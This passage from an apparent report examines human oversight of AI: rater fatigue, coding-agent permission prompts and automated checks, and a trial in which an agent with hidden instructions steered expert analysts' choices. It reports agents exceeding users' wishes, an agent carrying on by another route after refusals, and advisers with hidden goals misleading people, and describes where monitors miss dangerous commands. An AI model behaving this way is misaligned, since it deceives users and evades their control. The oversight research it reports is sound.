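Raters whose timers are too short could be given more time. If extra minutes turned all the hurried raters in the example into careful ones, the reward gap would go from zero back to 1.39. The best evidence that more time helps comes from other tasks, such as the inspection experiments in which people who could take longer found more flaws, and it is of little use for estimating how many minutes a rater needs to judge a chatbot answer. Extra time also doesn't help a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge or leaves the choice to a chatbot.

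Companies have been spending heavily on expert raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers to train and evaluate models, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more, compared with a median of $15 an hour in the CWA survey. But experts only help if they are given answers in their own field to rate. One worker with a PhD told CWA that the company had recruited for specific areas of biology and then gave almost everyone the same tasks. A company must also know who is doing the rating, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work.

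Asking raters to write reasons for their choices makes it harder for them to choose without reading, and shows what they based their choices on, but it is slow. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts helped to improve the instructions that an AI used for labelling text. They spent an average of 169 minutes when they wrote reasons for their labels and 53 minutes when they edited the instructions directly. A tired rater might also ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

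Another approach is to agree on the reasons beforehand. According to the Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable enough, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for a good answer in their field. Each task on one such project took hours. Checking a criterion such as "states the notice period correctly" leaves less room for a bias towards length than judging which answer is better, though the people writing the criteria can still leave out something important.

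AI can also help with the checking. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3, an OpenAI model, scored 0.58 against the workers' average rating. Individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others, even though they had to explain the problems they found. The researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. An AI judge is therefore a plausible second reader for tired or inexpert raters. But agreeing with the average doesn't prove that the AI is right, since an AI that shared the crowd's preference for long answers would also score well. Mitchell and colleagues worry that, as companies rely more on AI feedback for training, human feedback will lose its power to correct the models.

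Keeping a record of disagreement costs less than any of these. Developers often reduce several ratings of the same answers to a majority vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved each person's ratings could do better than a majority vote on subjective tasks. In the worked example, a 50–50 split makes the two answers look equally good. If the company had recorded who gave each rating and how long it took, it could see that 80% of the slow ratings favoured the better answer, compared with only 20% of the fast ones. Outside researchers can seldom make this comparison because the available datasets rarely include workload, breaks or time on task, but companies that time every task already have much of the data.

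## Approval prompts in coding agents

Unlike raters, whose job is to judge AI output, software developers who use coding agents review the AI's actions while trying to get other work done. A coding agent is an AI system that, given a request such as "fix the login page", reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, using the result of each step to choose the next. Some commands delete files, install software or send data to other machines, so many agents stop before running them and show a permission prompt, where the developer can allow or refuse the action.

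Most prompts show only the command, on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, rates this format the least informative. The command "rm -rf dist/", for instance, deletes the folder "dist" and everything in it. That is routine if the project can rebuild the folder but a disaster if the folder holds the only copy of something, and the prompt doesn't show which is the case.

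The actions also come quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A typical session had about four instructions from the user, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had reported 93% in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, with many users approving prompts by reflex.

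A low refusal rate doesn't show on its own that users approve requests without checking them, since most requests are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that an automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves about 99% of the requests it handles. Claude Code's users refuse a larger share of requests than this reviewer does. The comparison is loose because the two products require approval for different things, and because people sometimes refuse a safe command when they want the agent to try something else.

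Many users take steps to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, allowing, for example, any Python program. It also found that 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

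The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw, so it excludes users who turned prompts off and approved everything in advance. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so at least six involved both. People don't report the times automatic approval causes no trouble, so these counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is.

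### Why people send back plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions.

Users may exercise more judgment when reviewing a plan because it covers matters they have views on. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. When users review a single command, they are judging a method they had already delegated. The prompt also omits the commands before and after, which may determine whether that command is safe. A plan shows the steps together and appears only once, and sending it back wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

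But plans may simply be wrong more often. A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough reason to reject it. If users object to 3% of steps wherever they meet them, the chance that a plan of 16 steps contains at least one they object to is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

so people who read plans no more carefully than commands could produce both of Anthropic's figures. The number of steps is invented, but it isn't outlandish for a coding task. An agent also writes its plan early, when it knows least about what the user wants, and some rejections may only mean "add a test as well".

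An experiment could separate the explanations by showing some people a mistake in a plan and others the same mistake in a single command. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use, where nobody knows how many plans were faulty, so they don't yet show that people catch more mistakes when reviewing plans. They are still a reason to try moving review to plans. Even if people are equally attentive in both cases, one decision about 16 steps interrupts them less than 16 separate decisions.

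### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They used Claude Code in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

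Human testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI system that decides whether an action may go ahead, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Both blocked 137 of the commands. The check blocked another 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed.

| | Human blocked | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
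| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. That is a detection rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch.

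Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed the same.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures when it announced that the check would become the default for most individual and team accounts. The article doesn't list the commands that the testers saw. It calls the testers "professional testers", but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's blog post about the announcement, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". It is therefore unclear how many had the expertise to recognise the danger.

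The artificial project could have affected the result in either direction. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so it is unclear whether one tester in seven is vigilant and would catch nearly all such commands, or whether every tester would catch about one in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully would help an employer only in the first case. Airports can tell which screeners are more vigilant because each one sees many planted images.

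For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% doesn't prove that individual testers got tired. People who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who had reached 50 prompts. To rule this out, the vendor would have had to choose the dangerous command's position at random in advance and test everyone who was due to reach it. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command.

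The most important omission is a count of safe commands wrongly blocked, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article partly addresses this with other data. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. These errors do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to continue. But that version also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those 52 were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people do stop some unwanted actions on real projects, possibly including some that the check would let through.

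Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was 6.3% in sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which may differ between the modes for reasons unrelated to how actions were approved.

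People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds. The average player caught about 66% of the threats, and players caught 88% of the most obviously destructive ones. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to find them. The testers had no warning and met one threat among dozens of harmless requests. Rarity alone makes people miss more threats, as it does in airport screening. The players had also chosen to play a game about computer security, so the frequency of threats can't explain the whole difference.

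The game data include a count of false alarms, which Anthropic's study lacks. Players blocked the deletion of a "dist" folder 45% of the time, although it was harmless in the game. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. More information on the screen didn't always help. Players most often missed a familiar-looking command that ran a script to send data to an outside server. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed what the script did.

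The human detection rate would have to be more than six times what Anthropic measured to match the check's 89%. The study's flaws are therefore unlikely to change which did better on clearly dangerous commands, provided the check's false alarms were about as rare in the study as on employees' work. The study is less informative about how well a careful developer would do on a system they know well. Anthropic concedes that for people who review every action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

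### The shortcuts developers take

Interviews suggest that developers oversee coding agents mainly before and after they run. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many set limits and worked out a plan with the agent before it started, but they rarely watched it run. They did most of their checking on the finished code, which they found harder to review than code they had written themselves. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed other parts.

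To get through this work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Relying on the plan, the tests or the summary replaces a long check with a short one that usually gives the same answer. These short checks fail when the agent departs from a good plan, the tests don't cover the fault, or the summary leaves it out. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because it removes scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake by accident. One developer who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

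Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check in full. The developers didn't use them everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dividing limited attention this way is reasonable if the developer correctly judges which work matters. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents.

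Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour. The result with the 1,053 testers suggests that people read less carefully than they think, or that reading a command often isn't enough to recognise the danger.

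About three-quarters of participants said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Deadlines made them less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or haste.

Showing developers more of what the agent did may not solve the problem. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed lists and summaries of an agent's steps. The full lists were overwhelming, and the summaries could hide errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a redesign that was meant to help people find errors but raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

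### Letting software approve the routine actions

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check unless the user has chosen otherwise. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October the company announced that it would also make the check the default in most of its Claude apps.

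OpenAI's version begins with a sandbox, where the agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. The automated reviewer considers only requests to act beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Anthropic reports that a sandbox alone cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

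Fewer requests could also make reviews of the remaining ones more reliable, because tired reviewers catch less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that sending more actions to a person can make the result less safe. The testers' detection rates give a rough illustration. Suppose reviewers who see every request catch 5 of every 100 dangerous commands. Now suppose a filter sends them only the riskiest requests, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, and they catch 17% of those because they are less tired. They would stop about 15, even though the other 10 run without review. This assumes that fatigue caused the drop from 17% to 5%, and stopping 15 in 100 is still poor.

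*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people review actions more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. This group was no stricter, blocking 54% of the seven.

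A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action one at a time, after statistical adjustment. Some participants joined this group later, without random assignment. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead when asked, so the result didn't come from careless "allow" rules.

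Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone is spared hundreds of them. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Most people in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome. Still, the experiment shows why it matters who makes the final decision. If Anthropic's check had only warned the testers, and they had made the same choices they made without a warning, 800 of the 937 commands it blocked would have gone ahead.

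### Showing people the consequence

The other response is to improve what the remaining prompts show. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file earlier, which a normal prompt doesn't show.

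In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The most elaborate prompt repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice rows. It left the user to decide whether this broke the instruction.

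| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

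Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The prompts in the last two rows contain the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the organised prompt led to an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals (95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more), so the benefit is plausible but unproven. It also seemed to disappear in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

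The better prompt takes twice as long to read as the short one, and it leads people to refuse slightly more of the safe requests. Developers who already turn off quick prompts are unlikely to tolerate slow ones unless they are rare. At 33 seconds each, OpenAI's 720 requests would take more than six and a half hours to review, but the three that reached the user would take less than two minutes. The two responses therefore work better together, with software handling routine requests and a fuller prompt for the few that need a person.

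### What is left for the developer

Some decisions need the user because only the user knows the answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to the action. Users can supply that knowledge before the agent acts by setting the goal, saying what is off limits and approving the plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. OpenAI warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security and isn't designed to catch an AI that is strategically hiding its intentions.

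Claude Code falls back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The developer then takes over when something unusual is happening, possibly after hours of not watching the agent. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms, where operators lack the current picture of the process that they need. A record of what the agent tried and why the check blocked it would help, and 58% of the people who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions wanted lasting logs.

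Coding tools also need to make clearer what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit they had tried to set. The researchers suggest letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

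The largest remaining task is reviewing the finished code, and automated approval may add to it. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use automated approval complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review). Those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. But if automated approval caused the increase and a team has no more hours for review, colleagues have about 20% less time to review each pull request.

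## Expert analysts advised by an AI agent

Reviewers who miss an AI system's mistakes often lack time, authority or knowledge of the subject. The participants in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 seemed to have all three. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (methods for working out what causes what) to evaluate a farm programme with the help of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in such work the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. The trial tested this assumption on decisions with more than one reasonable answer.

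### A farm programme and five coin flips

Each analyst played the lead analyst of a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. According to 凤凰网, the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4%. Each analyst received data on the farms and submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

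Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make on the way.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much their results changed over time | By their level of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
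| How to weight the farms | All equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

The first decision shows how much can depend on such a choice. For example, a 100-hectare farm might harvest 500 tonnes and spend $100,000 on running costs before taking the advice, then harvest 525 tonnes and spend $104,000 afterwards.

per hectare: 5.25 / 5.00 = 1.05, a gain of 5%

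per $1,000 spent: 5.05 / 5.00 ≈ 1.01, a gain of 1%

The programme clears the board's threshold on the first measure but not on the second, and a competent analyst could defend using either one. The first measure shows whether the advice helps a farm grow more on the land it has, which matters because a farm can't easily get more land. But if the advice is to buy more fertiliser, the extra crop may not be worth the extra cost, which only the second measure takes into account. However, a farm can improve its result on the second measure by spending less and growing less.

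For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting any data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

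### What the coin decided

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. Suppose that in a share s of decisions the analyst goes wherever the agent leads, and that in the rest the analyst's own view happens to match the coin half the time. Then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. On this reading, the coin settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

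When the agent argued against a position that analysts already held, 60% of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. This estimate probably rests on a few dozen decisions, because in 77% of cases the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the programme if their agent favoured that, but the result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110). The board's threshold probably limited the agent's influence on recommendations, since an analyst who has just reported a 6% gain can hardly advise ending the programme.

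But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82% of the recommendations from the leans on the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With two possible leans on each decision, there were 16 combinations and only about three analysts for each, so the 82% could easily be some way off. Still, the yield example shows how an agent could change the recommendation without arguing for the change.

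The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 analysts had started. This hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline results.

### Did expertise help?

凤凰网 reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the agent influenced people. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Nearly a third of the analysts had worked in data analysis for two years or less, and they knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field.

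Even the best experts can do worse with a computer's help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

Expertise may protect people better when there is a mistake to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less.

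The agent in Anthropic's trial may also have prevented mistakes, though the trial doesn't show how many. Serious flaws in method or code affected 6% of the analyses done with the agent (about three) and 55% of those done without it (six of eleven). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in flaw rates, but because only eleven analysts worked without the agent, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Those eleven may also have been less skilled from the start, because the coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who had an agent.

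Analysts with an agent typically finished 25 minutes sooner than those without, which suggests that they had time to ask about the alternatives.

### Persuasion or inattention

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The usual measures of over-reliance count how often people accept wrong answers, and this trial had none. KIberblick points out that a review looking only for errors would find nothing to object to. A second expert could check any of the 16 possible combinations of analytical choices and approve it.

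An analyst who starts with no opinion about yield measures and accepts a good argument for one has arguably used judgment. The analysts evidently took in what the agent told them. Most later recalled their decisions accurately, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word.

In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, so many analysts heard the case for only one. Most of those convinced by the argument for yield per hectare would have been convinced by the opposite argument if the coin toss had assigned the agent that side. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Asking analysts for the best argument against their own choice would help distinguish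 these, since someone who had weighed both options could give one.

Only 15% of analysts mentioned the agent in their justifications, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This doesn't prove they were unaware of its influence, because people asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. The analysts were also responsible for the report, so they had some right to call it theirs. But a board reading those justifications would think it had received an independent expert opinion, when chance had decided much of the analysis.

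In another study described by The Transmitter, estate agents valued homes after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had gone by the property and the neighbourhood. This is better evidence of a blind spot because the agents rejected the explanation rather than just leaving it out.

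The same readiness to be persuaded does more damage when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday matters such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior choice. These advisers moved people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, and between 76% and 87% of the people they misled still called them helpful. The result may not apply to work like the analysts', because professionals might recognise a bad statistical method more easily than shoppers recognise a bad product.

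### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

An AI advised all the analysts in the main trial, so the trial can't show whether they would have followed a well-prepared colleague just as often. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of attributing a judgment to an AI rather than a colleague. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which 5 was too harsh and the fair mark was 8. Others saw one with a single correct answer, for which 5 was too lenient and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

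When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. Their marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair one when the 5 was labelled as the AI's and 1.4 points when it was labelled as the colleague's, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers and their counties, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points).

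The mark itself influenced teachers more than who they thought had given it. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them 3 points out. Even those who thought a colleague had given it removed only about half of that error on average, although the list in front of them implied the right mark. But they may not all have wanted to give that mark. Some commented that they also consider illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's family when they grade.

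An AI label could also make reviewers intervene more, and the lenient marks were a test of this. Teachers ended up 1.8 points from the fair mark with the AI's label and 1.9 with the colleague's. This difference is consistent with more intervention under the AI label but is well within the range of chance (the adjusted interval runs from 0.6 points closer to the fair mark with the AI's label to 0.4 further away). A further analysis suggests that teachers who thought poorly of the AI's ability and sense of responsibility corrected its lenient marks more strictly. Since they gave those opinions after grading, the analysis can't establish cause and is only a hint that a label can make reviewers stricter.

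According to the same kind of analysis, teachers deferred to harsh marks mostly because they believed that a strict AI is a competent one. This is hard to reconcile with their ratings, since they rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers showed the clearest tendency to accept harsh AI marks, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to say who is most at risk.

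### One agent behind many reports

Even if an agent is no more persuasive than a colleague, it can advise far more people. Analysts working alone bring different habits to a question, so a reader of several reports can see where the answer depends on the method. If the analysts all consult an agent with the same preferences, their reports may agree because of those preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no side to argue, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

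Suppose analysts left to themselves would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. Two of them would then make the same choice half the time. If their agents favour the same option and each analyst follows 86% of the time, the two will agree in

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of decisions. They would make all four choices alike about 33% of the time, instead of 6%. A board that commissioned a second report to check the first would often be paying to hear from the same agent again. These figures are probably too high, because an agent that merely has a preference may be less persuasive than one with instructions to argue for it.

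According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn of a false consensus and of AI safety reviews becoming less independent. If safety researchers let an agent choose their methods, its preferences could influence their conclusions about whether similar systems are safe.

Agents may be less uniform than the 91% suggests. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and both agents' estimates were mostly similar to the teams' estimates.

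The two findings are compatible, because an agent can try 53 versions and still favour the same one each time it has to choose. But they show that uniformity depends on the task and how one measures it.

An agent's preferences also depend on what it has been told. When Alizadeh and colleagues instructed Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by contrast, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An employer who wrote an agent's standing instructions could therefore influence every analysis in the organisation, perhaps unintentionally.

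### Asking for the other side

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also want analysts to state their assumptions, and want tools to flag judgment calls as they arise. They say organisations should decide which choices need a person's independent judgment and set aside time for them. The trial tested none of these remedies, because it varied only which side the agent took.

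The study suggests that asking for users' views first might help them keep their own judgment. Analysts who had already taken a side kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent opposed them, whereas analysts overall went against the agent only 14% of the time. But people who take a side early may be more confident, so requiring everyone to do so might have less effect. In the heart-sound experiment, judging before seeing the AI's answer gave doctors no protection.

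Hearing both cases seems more promising for choices like these, since the analysts mostly lacked the argument for the other option. But if the agent argues one case slightly better, a balanced format could hide its preference.

Clear instructions may also help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent given the same medical evidence produced different results when the supposed cause of disease was a vaccine than when it was alcohol or an unnamed exposure. The difference shrank when the researchers specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. This worked because the researchers knew the right analysis. An analyst with no view about yield measures can't give the agent such an instruction.

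Turner, who writes about data science, proposes standing instructions that make the agent list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing a report, Turner wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. For the cooperative, that would mean running all 16 combinations of the four analytical choices, which an agent can do quickly. If the programme cleared the threshold in 15 of them, the choices would hardly matter. If it did so in eight, the analyst could show the board which choices changed the result, and the board could decide whether it cared more about land or costs.

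## Changing the system to fit the reviewer: law and design proposals

Turner's standing instructions help only the analysts who write them. A law can require changes from everyone who sells or uses an AI system. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Its rules on human oversight are mainly in Article 14.

### What Article 14 requires, and from whom

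The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web edition of the text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must also supply the system in a form that enables a reviewer to:

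- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those reviewers. If the system seems to present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

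Neither article imposes duties on the reviewer, so on paper the system and the employer adapt to the reviewer. But the articles don't limit how many outputs a reviewer may receive or set a minimum time for each, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A bank could buy a system with an excellent screen, train one reviewer thoroughly and send that person 600 loan decisions a day. The reviewer would then have to adapt by reading faster. A regulator might object that the reviewer lacks the "necessary support", but the articles contain no figure to judge this by.

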